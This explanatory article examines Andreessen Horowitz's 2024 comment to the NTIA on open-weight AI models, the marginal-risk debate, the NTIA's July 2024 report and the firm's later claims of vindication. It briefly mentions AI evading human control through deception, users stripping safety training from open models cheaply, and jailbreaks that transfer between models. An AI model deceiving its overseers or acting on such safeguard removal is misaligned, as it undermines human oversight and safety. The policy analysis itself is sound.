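# Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open-weight AI models

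## What the government asked in 2024, and why

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, held a consultation on whether the government should restrict open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm also known as a16z, filed a written comment under its legal name, AH Capital Management, L.L.C. The firm argued against treating open-weight models more strictly than closed ones, which developers keep to themselves and let the public use only through a service. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being, and a16z later cited the agency's report as a turning point in its favour.

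### Model weights and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the learned numbers in those calculations. During training, an algorithm works through large amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. The NTIA's launch announcement of 21 February 2024 called weights "distillations of knowledge". Training is the expensive part, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights can skip it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models, whose weights were available to download, cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of processor time at February 2024 cloud prices.

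A developer can release a model's weights but withhold the training data and code, so "open" covers a range of practices. The weights matter most for policy because of what people can do with them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA's report from the consultation, lists three consequences of releasing them.

The first is that other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove this safeguard and then share the altered copy. Closed models have a weaker form of the same problem, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards ("jailbreaks"),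 and some developers let customers fine-tune through an online interface. But the developer of a closed model can screen what customers submit and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning. The NTIA found that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

A developer that releases a model openly also loses control of it and can no longer see what users do with it. Kapoor and colleagues call open release "irreversible". A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can go on sharing them. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Licence terms do little to stop someone who means to ignore them.

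Finally, users can run the model on their own machines or on computers they rent. A hospital or a bank can then work with confidential records without sending them to an AI company. The same privacy protects users with bad intentions, because the developer never sees their requests. How much it protects them depends partly on the model's size. The NTIA suggested that legal tools such as takedown requests are more likely to work in commercial data centres, where the largest and most heavily used models tend to run.

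### The executive order behind the request

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 covers models whose weights are "widely available", for example because someone has posted them on the internet. According to the section, such availability can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The only risk it names is that people may disable the protections a developer has built into a model. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the work and had to consult the State Department.

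The section required the consultation to cover at least three topics: the risks from people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards; the benefits to innovation and research, including AI safety research; and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both.

Biden limited the exercise to what the order calls dual-use foundation models. A model has to meet several conditions to count as one:

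- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from raw data, without people labelling each example);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, a measure of size that for practical purposes counts the weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

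The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

The definition included models that someone could "easily" modify into dangerous ones, even if the developer shipped them with safeguards, so a company could not take its model out of the category by training it to refuse. The size condition, however, excluded much of what developers were releasing at the time. The NTIA acknowledged that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit, and that better techniques were letting small models match older, larger ones. Parameter count is also a poor guide to the danger of image and video generators,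 since some small ones do real harm.

### The questions

On 21 February 2024, the NTIA announced a request for comment, which is a published list of questions that anyone may answer in writing before an agency acts or reports. The request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 February under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Comments were due on 27 March.

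The NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most with several parts. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the consultation for the Canadian think tank CIGI, counted 52 questions in all. Some concerned definitions, such as when weights become "widely available" and whether a threshold of, say, 10,000 or a million recipients would make sense. In the same group, the NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate how long open models take to match a closed model's performance, and whether that interval would change. This matters to a regulator because, if open models reliably catch up after some months, today's closed models show what everyone will soon be able to download.

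In its second and third questions, which were central to the dispute, the NTIA asked what risks and benefits widely available weights have that withheld weights do not. It wanted the risks compared with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". Its questions about benefits covered competition, scientific research, safety, equity and national security.

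The NTIA then asked whether developers could build safeguards that survive release, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost, and how reliably. It asked whether the history of open-source software was a useful guide, what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting" availability, and whether hosting services should refuse models that fall short of some safety standard. It also asked whether the amount of computation used to train a model was a sound long-term trigger for rules. The executive order used such a trigger elsewhere, set at 10²⁶ operations.

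The NTIA could not regulate open-weight models itself. It advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and section 4.6 only gave it the task of reporting. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, made the same point in its submission, *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), which said the agency "is not a policymaking body". If the NTIA had recommended restrictions, another part of government would have had to impose them. The stakes were still considerable, because a recommendation to the president would have provided a justification for any later rule.

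### Marginal risk

The NTIA was asking about what is known as marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors set out the idea at length in their paper dated 27 February 2024, the day after the request appeared. Most were academics, but several worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations with an interest in open release.

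A person who wants accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic can get it from an open model, and no company can refuse the request or even notice it. A closed model may refuse, and its developer can block the account, though a persistent user may find a way around this. A search engine leads to much the same facts on public web pages. The open model therefore adds little danger, even though it looks worse when compared only with the closed one. If a later open model could coach a novice through laboratory work that no public source explains, and closed models dependably refused to, neither alternative would have helped the novice, and all of the extra danger would count as marginal risk.

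Kapoor and colleagues leaned towards the first view for the models of the time. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, and then asks how much risk open models add. The last two steps are to consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient as evidence that open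 models had increased the risk.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed marginal risk in two cases and reached opposite conclusions. It found the risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for the purpose and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. That early 2024 finding rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The paper found the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators let unskilled people produce pictures of a specific person, the software runs on a phone or laptop, and users easily get round any guardrails. This harm was already well documented.

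Asking about marginal risk is a good discipline, but it settles less than people on either side sometimes hoped. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the concept offers no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, so it cannot by itself tell a developer whether to release a model. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and they set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Their main finding was that research up to then could not establish how large the marginal risk was for most kinds of misuse. People who put the burden of proof on restriction will read that as a reason to leave open models alone, while people who worry most about a release that nobody can undo will read it as a reason to wait.

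### The answers

The NTIA reported 332 written comments in a notice of 5 April 2024. The Open Source Initiative gave the number as 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Aaronson removed duplicates and counted 326, of which 74 per cent came from individuals and 9 per cent from firms.

Most commenters favoured openness, though they often acknowledged some risk. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, opposed any restriction on open models and compared the debate to earlier fights over encryption. a16z was also on this side. Others took positions in between. OpenAI, whose position Aaronson summarises, supported both open and closed releases but said that keeping weights closed had let it deal with risks it discovered only after launch. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, for the Center for a New American Security, thought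 that open-weight models had some of the benefits of open-source software but differed from it in important ways. At the other end, the Center for AI Policy, in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), wanted the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), conceded that current systems were probably not capable of catastrophe and based its case on future ones.

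The majority view among commenters does not reliably reflect public opinion. Aaronson found that most people who commented under their own names had a direct stake, and that few ordinary consumers took part. She also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, which gave respondents a short version of each side's case. In that poll, 23 per cent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 per cent were opposed and the rest did not know.

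It is hard to tell how much the comments influenced the NTIA. The agency wrote that it had based its report "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with outside experts, but Aaronson objects that it barely referred to the comments and never summarised them. She did find one public sign that officials had been listening. On 21 March, while the consultation was still open, NTIA head Alan Davidson told an audience in Washington that the agency had already learned the importance of looking at marginal risks and benefits.

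## What Andreessen Horowitz argued

a16z's comment had two parts. It set out benefits that open-weight models have and closed ones lack, and it warned officials against broad claims that open models are more dangerous. The Open Source Initiative, an advocacy group that also took part in the consultation, boiled the comment down to two sentences, which give the firm's conclusions but little of its reasoning. The NTIA quoted some of the reasoning in the endnotes to its report: a passage on competition from page 11 of the comment and one on systemic failure from page 20.

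### Competition

On page 11, a16z wrote that open models increase competition because they do not confine AI to "gatekeeper companies with the most market power or resources", so developers who would "otherwise have been boxed out" can take part.

The argument starts with the cost of training a model. The NTIA puts that cost at around $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and few companies can pay that much. A start-up that cannot train its own model has to rent access to one whose owner sets the price and can end the arrangement. If the weights are public, the start-up begins with a finished model that nobody can take away. More companies can therefore enter the market, and the owners of closed models have to compete with them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, added in its own comment that open alternatives make it cheaper for customers to change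 supplier. A company that has built its product around one developer's interface may have to rebuild much of that product to switch.

Most of this argument is sound for businesses that build products on top of models. It is weaker for businesses that make the models, which a16z also included when it wrote of competition in "the development and improvement of foundation models". Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, who favoured openness, drew this distinction in a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They expected open models to reduce concentration in downstream markets but thought them unlikely to do so in computing and specialised hardware, where a few suppliers dominate. Meta, which gave its Llama models away, planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, worth $7 billion at a conservative $20,000 each. A start-up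 that fine-tunes Llama avoids this expense but depends on Meta to keep paying it and to keep releasing the models.

The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups raised that dependence in a joint comment. They wrote that large developers may benefit from outside work on their open models and later withdraw their commitment to openness, knowing that smaller rivals cannot carry on alone. They also pointed out that nothing obliges the big cloud companies to host open models, and that these companies have their own models to favour. Hugging Face's comment partly answered the concern about cloud companies. It said that programmers had adapted open models to run on a single graphics processor or even an ordinary processor, so some users need no cloud provider.

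The competitive pressure that open models put on sellers of closed models also depends on how far the open models lag behind. Withers warned that rising costs and growing secrecy could lengthen the lag. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) later rejected the claim that open-source generative AI disrupts entrenched oligopolies and argued for holding open and closed systems to the same legal standards.

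### Reliance on a few closed models

On page 20, a16z argued that "algorithmic monocultures" create systemic risk, because the effects of a compromised model "could be widespread and pervasive". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety. Similarly, if banks, hospitals and employers all rely on the same few closed models, they share those models' faults.

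Kleinberg and Raghavan had already described the idea in a 2021 paper on monoculture, which the NTIA cites beside a16z's comment. They identified two dangers. When everyone uses the same algorithm, an unexpected shock can hit them all at once, and decisions can become worse overall even without a shock. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, described how a person wrongly rejected by one widely used system may get the same answer from every employer or lender.

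a16z's premise about shared faults is hard to dispute. The step from there to open weights needs another premise, that open release produces models which differ from one another in the ways that matter, and this often fails. Thousands of developers may fine-tune the same Llama model, and their versions will inherit many of its weaknesses. Even separately trained models can share some: the NTIA notes that a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude, both closed. Repair is harder too. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers in one go, while the users of an open model each have to install the corrected version.

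Open weights help with one kind of failure, because a company that holds its own copy of a model keeps working when a supplier has an outage, goes bankrupt or withdraws a product. But protection against monoculture depends on the number of independently built models in use, so a market with eight closed developers could be better protected than one in which everybody builds on Llama.

### Innovation, bias and outside expertise

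According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, a16z also wrote that open models promote innovation, protect against bias and benefit from the "collective expertise" of the wider AI community. The summary doesn't include the firm's reasons, but other commenters who held the same view explained theirs. They argued that a developer has a limited staff, and that when anyone can examine the weights, more people look for errors and biases and some will find ones the developer missed. IBM argued that outside evaluations are severely limited without this "deep access".

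There are good examples of research done with open models. Google researchers who studied how language models memorise their training data wrote that the work would not have been possible without the open models and data of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Google's comment mentioned a method outside researchers had developed to reduce gender bias in BERT, an earlier language model that Google had released. The Center for Democracy and Technology cited work that cut the computing power needed to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small open model, by a factor of ten. If that technique works on other models, it lowers costs for everyone, including the developers of closed models.

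The phrase "protect against bias" is nevertheless too strong. Open weights let people look for bias and correct it, but this helps only if someone does the work and users adopt the corrected model. Hugging Face, which supported openness, acknowledged that poor documentation makes such checks less effective, and many open-weight developers do not publish their training data, where much of the bias originates. Users can also remove ethical safeguards from an open model about as easily as safety ones, as Anthony Barrett noted in a comment he submitted as an individual.

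The gain from outside expertise depends on how much anyone can learn from a model's weights, which a16z had overstated a few months earlier. In November 2023, the firm published a letter to President Biden, co-signed by technologists and company founders, objecting to parts of his executive order. The letter stated that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how a model arrives at its output. This was wrong, because researchers at the time could explain only small parts of what happens inside a large model. If the claim had been true, it would have greatly helped the firm's case, because anyone could have inspected a released model for hidden dangers. Neither the Open Source Initiative's summary nor the passages that the NTIA quoted contain the claim, but they are too short to show that a16z had dropped it.

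Some commenters thought that developers could provide most of the research benefits without publishing weights. RAND, a policy research organisation, recommended "structured access", in which outsiders use a model through an interface that its developer controls. Barrett proposed giving independent researchers protected access. Either arrangement would help an auditor test a model for bias, but would be less useful to a researcher whose project the developer dislikes, because the developer still decides who gets access.

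### Claims about danger

a16z's central request was that the NTIA be wary of "generalized claims about the risks of Open Models" and of calls to treat them differently from closed ones. Set out in full, the reasoning runs roughly as follows. Special rules for open models make sense only if openness itself adds danger. A general statement that AI could help criminals or terrorists does not establish this, because it applies to closed models as well. Officials who have nothing better than general statements therefore have no basis for special rules.

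This argument applies the marginal risk test again. It is valid, but it doesn't rebut specific claims about what changes when weights become public, and the best opposing comments made such claims.

OpenAI wrote that it had recently worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-backed groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It said it could not have done this if the models' weights had been public, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

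The example shows a real but temporary advantage of closed models over open ones. A group that loses its account can move to an open model once a comparable one exists. Stability AI, which released open image generators, wrote in its comment that Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 within about eight months. So by March 2024 cutting a hacker off from GPT-3.5 achieved little, though losing access to GPT-4 probably still mattered. OpenAI limited its point to what it called "at-the-time leading models", and it is right about those.

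The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, wrote about Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced it with open weights in February 2024. Less than a month later, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous capabilities out of an open model "is far from final".

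Nobody was hurt, and these viruses are not known to cause disease; doctors use modified forms of them to deliver gene therapy. The case shows that others can quickly put back what a developer left out of an open-weight model. The centre knew of no published study of how much tools like Evo would help someone design a biological weapon. It did not ask for export controls on open models in 2024, but it wanted the government to prepare them in case the danger became real. Evo, with 7 billion parameters, fell below the executive order's size threshold.

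The Center for AI Policy went furthest of the three, calling for the weights of high-risk models to be kept out of circulation. It also asked for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. It estimated from scores on standard tests that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. If so, regulators had about that long to act on a dangerous capability once it appeared in a closed model.

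The case for acting before release is that published weights cannot be recalled and safety training can be removed cheaply. The NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed this training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, leaving the model's abilities intact. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which models are "high-risk" before there is evidence of harm, and restricting a model by mistake deprives the public of all the benefits a16z listed.

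a16z's own position has the opposite defect. A rule that takes no account of openness cannot reflect the fact that OpenAI can withdraw a model it turns out to have misjudged and Meta cannot. Nor does a demand for better evidence settle the firm's disagreement with the Center for AI Policy, because some of the evidence will arrive only after the decision.

### Whose interests

a16z asked for particular suspicion of claims from "AI companies seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The motive is plausible. A rule against publishing weights would burden companies that give models away and would spare those that sell access, so a seller of closed models could profit by exaggerating the danger.

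This account doesn't describe the consultation well, though. According to the Open Source Initiative's summaries, Google said that open models make it easier for organisations of all sizes to compete, and Microsoft asked for policies that foster a healthy open-source ecosystem. Even OpenAI supported both open and closed releases. The clearest calls for keeping weights closed came from the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two non-profits that don't sell models.

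The same suspicion applies to a16z. In December 2023 the firm led a large funding round for Mistral AI, the developer of Mixtral. It was also an early investor in Databricks, a data company that released its own open-weight model on 27 March 2024, the day comments were due. Databricks told the NTIA that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, sat on Meta's board. a16z also invested in closed developers. It led a 2023 funding round for Character.AI, a chatbot company that did not release its models, and press reports in April 2023 named it among the buyers of OpenAI shares. On balance the firm still stood to gain from openness, because a venture capital firm backs many small companies that build on other people's models, and free models cut their costs.

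In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (December 2025), a response to another government request for information, Andreessen Horowitz states near the beginning that its funds hold investments in many AI developers, including open-source ones. This later disclosure is not evidence that the 2024 comment included a similar one.

A stake in the outcome is a good reason to check an argument, since an interested party may leave out awkward facts, but it doesn't make the argument false. Public weights save a start-up the cost of training whether or not a16z owns part of the start-up. Likewise, OpenAI could not have cut off the hackers if they had been running its models themselves, whatever OpenAI gains from keeping its weights private. It is more useful to ask how easily an outsider can verify each claim. Economists can study whether open models bring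 new companies into a market. OpenAI's account of the hackers is harder to check, because most of the evidence is held by OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

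## What the NTIA recommended, and how it compares with the comment

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, because it thought there was not enough evidence to conclude that restrictions "are currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

The agency thought models were changing too quickly for anyone to say whether the benefits of open models exceeded their risks, either overall or in a particular field such as cybersecurity. It also did not find that open models were safe. A ban would have made it harder to compare the benefits and risks, since researchers and officials learn about open models largely by studying the ones that exist.

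### Which risks counted

To count as marginal, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

- it differs in size between open dual-use foundation models and closed ones;
- it is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models;
- it comes from future open models, over and above those already in circulation.

The reason for the third condition is that nobody can recall published weights. If a new open model is no more dangerous than the ones people already have, blocking it protects nobody. The NTIA considered this condition most relevant to policies that would restrict weights.

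Few harms pass all three tests. The agency found that open image generators had worsened the problem of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults more than closed models and older tools had. But these generators are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the best known, has 860 million parameters, far below the executive order's threshold. The agency discussed the harm by extrapolating from small models to large ones, and acknowledged that a rule for dual-use foundation models would miss the software people were using. The best-documented harm from open weights was therefore weak evidence for restricting the models Biden had asked about.

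The NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding is little evidence about the next generation of models, which the third condition concerns. Most research examines models already released, so the agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a dangerous model was released. People who wanted restrictions in 2024 therefore needed evidence that the research methods of the time could hardly supply.

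### Three policies

The agency weighed three policies: restricting weights, monitoring while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean banning the publication of some weights, controlling their export, or requiring developers to release a model in stages and check for harm at each one. Fewer criminals and hostile states could then build on the models. The NTIA weighed this benefit against the loss to research, including safety research, and the chance that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules. If developers abroad kept publishing similar weights, the danger would persist despite US restrictions. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

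Under the third policy, the government could either leave developers and researchers to deal with the risks or promote open models through subsidies and its own purchasing. This policy would burden developers least. The NTIA rejected it because it would make it harder for the government to understand how risks were developing and prepare a response. Promoting openness could also make many of the risks worse.

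The remaining option was monitoring, which would give the government time to hire experts and learn about the technology, and allow it to aim any later measure at a particular risk. Meanwhile, the public would keep the benefits of open weights. The NTIA acknowledged that monitoring is expensive, that reporting duties burden small companies most, and that compelled disclosures could expose trade secrets. It also acknowledged that monitoring done badly could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

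The agency did adopt part of the policy it had rejected. It wanted the government to support openness while monitoring for danger, and mentioned subsidies and the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. But the middle course depends on somebody doing the monitoring, because without it the government would in practice be following the hands-off policy.

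### Collecting and evaluating evidence

The NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its recommended cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it was therefore partly a plan to build that capacity.

The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence by encouraging audits and disclosure by developers and, "if appropriate", requiring both. The agency was especially interested in audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones, as a preview of later open models. The US AI Safety Institute, another Commerce Department body, already planned to test leading models before and after their launch. The NTIA also wanted the government to define which models needed testing before anyone published their weights, and to make the test results public as far as possible.

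Officials would then keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as the ability of an AI agent to affect the outside world, or social, such as how many people had adopted a system. Once an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider intervening.

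The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. A longer runway would give officials more warning, and restrictions work best during that time.

Commenters disagreed about how far open models lagged behind closed ones. Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's, and the Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI thought the lag was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to approach GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI said the main obstacle for open models was funding, which could disappear at the whim of a few wealthy people.

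Even the longer estimates leave little time for a government to find a danger, agree on what it means and pass a rule. The NTIA's report came nine months after the executive order that called for it, and it contained only recommendations. If Unlearn.AI's lower figure was right, an open model could have caught up before officials finished a review of that length.

The estimates also average over general ability, and a particular danger may not follow them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the NTIA that most biological design tools were open models from academic laboratories. If a capability appears first in an open model, there is no period when only closed models have it, so auditing closed models would give no advance warning.

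The NTIA did not want officials to judge models by size alone. It pointed out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only the larger model met the executive order's size condition. It listed ten factors for officials to consider, including a model's training data, its measured abilities and the number of people using it.

### From evidence to restrictions

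The NTIA left restrictions open as an option. The government could forbid any public access to a model, allow its use only as a hosted service, or require sites such as Hugging Face to exclude certain weights. The NTIA wrote that such measures would place heavy burdens on open developers and "should require significant evidence of risk".

The NTIA was less exact about how far the risks of open-weight models must outweigh the benefits to justify intervention. In one place it said it would consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially" outweigh marginal benefits, and in another it said it would keep restrictions available for cases where the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits. Those could be different standards, and the agency gave no way of measuring either.

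The appendix has a sample decision table for the risk that AI models enable more people to make a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person would still need when using the model, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to obtain, from a heavily regulated supplier to an ordinary shop.

Suppose evaluators find that someone with a relevant master's degree could succeed using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. For this case, the NTIA lists restricting certain classes of AI model or restricting the materials as possible responses. If the responsible agency recommended restricting the models and the government adopted that recommendation, developers could no longer freely publish the weights of models in those classes. The agency could also recommend neither. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the NTIA's sample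 response for the same person would be to do nothing, presumably because the existing controls would hinder that person.

The NTIA meant the table to illustrate a process and did not propose these thresholds for use. The table's restriction on models covers access to closed models as well as open weights, and neither indicator measures how much openness adds to the danger. Officials would have to work that out separately before justifying a rule for open models alone.

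### Where the agency and the firm agreed

The NTIA and a16z agreed most clearly that freely available weights help businesses that build on other companies' models to compete with established firms. The agency also agreed that outsiders should be able to examine models. It wrote that access to weights is necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for an exhaustive test, and makes it much easier to look for bias.

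Nevertheless, the NTIA was more cautious than a16z about bias. Users can also remove a developer's safeguards against biased output, so the NTIA wanted more research on whether open models substantially change the risk.

The agency partly accepted a16z's argument about monoculture. It thought open weights might reduce the risk by adding alternatives, but it also saw that a widely adopted open model could create a monoculture of its own.

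Both also opposed singling out open models without good reason. The NTIA valued the marginal risk test because it helps officials avoid rules for open models that are "unduly stricter" than those for comparable alternatives. The NTIA's reading of OpenAI's account of state-backed hackers also helps a16z's case. The hackers had chosen closed models, which suggested to the agency that adversaries might use them even when open ones were available.

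### Where they differed

On competition, a16z and the NTIA disagreed most about the companies that make the most advanced models. a16z had claimed that open models increase competition among these companies too. The NTIA thought open models were unlikely to have much effect there, because few companies could obtain the necessary computing power. It also warned that open weights might create an appearance of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. The NTIA's executive summary credits open models with decentralising control of the AI market, but its chapter on competition supports that claim only for the products that companies build on the models.

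The NTIA wrote that companies might give models away to make their own technology the standard, push rivals out and profit from other people's unpaid improvements. That concern applies to Meta, on whose board Marc Andreessen sat. The agency did not take up a16z's suspicion of AI companies that seek rules to protect themselves from competitors.

a16z mainly asked for equal treatment of open and closed models, which is compatible with monitoring because a government can monitor both without favouring either. Much of the evidence-gathering that the NTIA proposed would have applied to closed developers. The two conflict over what might follow the monitoring, because the NTIA kept open the possibility of rules for open weights alone. It also did not accept that one unsafe model on the market excuses the release of another. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models,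 with measures that might differ between them.

### Whether the comment influenced the result

The NTIA named a16z in two of the report's 286 endnotes, and neither supports the recommendation. Endnote 205 cites the academic paper from which the agency took the idea of monoculture, then quotes a16z on the subject. Endnote 183 quotes the firm on competition, along with Intel and two other commenters. In that quotation, a16z was writing about the companies that develop models, but the agency used it more narrowly, to support a sentence about new businesses selling products based on models.

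The NTIA quoted 17 other comments in a single endnote on marginal risk, the idea closest to a16z's central request, but did not quote a16z's. Davidson had already spoken publicly about marginal risks before comments were due.

There is better evidence that academics influenced the report. The NTIA cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues in more than a dozen endnotes and quoted its definition of marginal risk. The report's doubts about competition among the largest developers closely follow the comment that Stanford HAI published, which the report also quotes.

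The NTIA's agreement with a16z on the outcome is weak evidence that a16z persuaded the agency, because many others had asked for the same thing. The Reason Foundation and the Center for Data Innovation both urged the NTIA not to recommend restrictions. The Center also wanted American officials to defend open models abroad, which is close to the NTIA's recommendation that the United States lead international diplomacy on open models. GitHub, the software-hosting company, wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

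The recommendation as a whole most resembles the position of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted export controls ready but not yet in force.

The published record gives no reason to think that the recommendation would have been different if a16z had stayed silent. The firm could still have had an effect, because the agency also consulted people in meetings, which endnotes record poorly, and officials can learn from a comment without citing it.

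### How people received it

The government presented the report as good news for open developers. The NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness". Davidson's statement was more balanced and called for more active monitoring of the largest models. A fact sheet that the NTIA (2024) issued the same day was also closer to the report, and its headline was about monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. Someone who read only the press release might not realise that the agency had declined to say whether the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

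In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomed the agency's plans for outside research, greater transparency and more government expertise, and noted that it had itself asked for public funding of research. It also accepted the agency's view that open weights alone would not bring lasting competition.

The groups that wanted to keep powerful models closed got much less of what they wanted. The Center for AI Policy had asked for controls on high-risk weights, but the NTIA said only that controls might one day be appropriate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), had written mainly about the danger of people losing control of powerful autonomous systems. The NTIA addressed that danger chiefly in an endnote. It acknowledged that users could strip safeguards from an open model and give it more freedom to act than its developer intended, but it did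 not discuss the risk in depth because it considered the AI agents of the time too limited.

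## How the firm claimed vindication, and what has happened since

Other supporters of openness welcomed the NTIA's report. The Open Technology Institute (2024), in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy*, praised the agency's approach on the day of publication. So did the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that IBM and Meta founded. a16z's claim to vindication rests on later writing. In March 2025, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, summarised the firm's advice to the new Trump administration. They asked for continued support for open-source models but did not mention the NTIA's report.

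*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a 28 April 2026 essay by two of the firm's legal and policy staff, presents the NTIA's report as a turning point (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). They recall that after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, politicians, researchers and some AI companies treated open release as uniquely dangerous. Two senators proposed a licensing regime, and California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers guard against misuse of their models. The governor vetoed it. Ramaswamy and Perault write that "the public policy tide began to turn in 2024 and 2025", and their first evidence is the NTIA's report. They credit the "collective input" the agency received and do not single out a16z's own comment.

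### How the essay uses the report

Ramaswamy and Perault write that the NTIA "rebutted and questioned" the alleged dangers of open models and advised monitoring without restrictions. They describe the advice correctly, and "questioned" is fair, since the agency doubted, for example, that existing models gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did. But "rebutted" is too strong, because the NTIA mostly found the evidence too thin to settle the matter, and it accepted that open image generators had worsened the problem of sexual abuse imagery.

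The essay quotes the report on the benefits of openness but omits the NTIA's plan for acting on the risks. The agency wanted thresholds that could trigger intervention, was willing to make audits compulsory, and kept restrictions available. The essay later concedes that the advice against restrictions was for "the short term". Journalists had noticed this limit at once, as in the PBS headline *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024).

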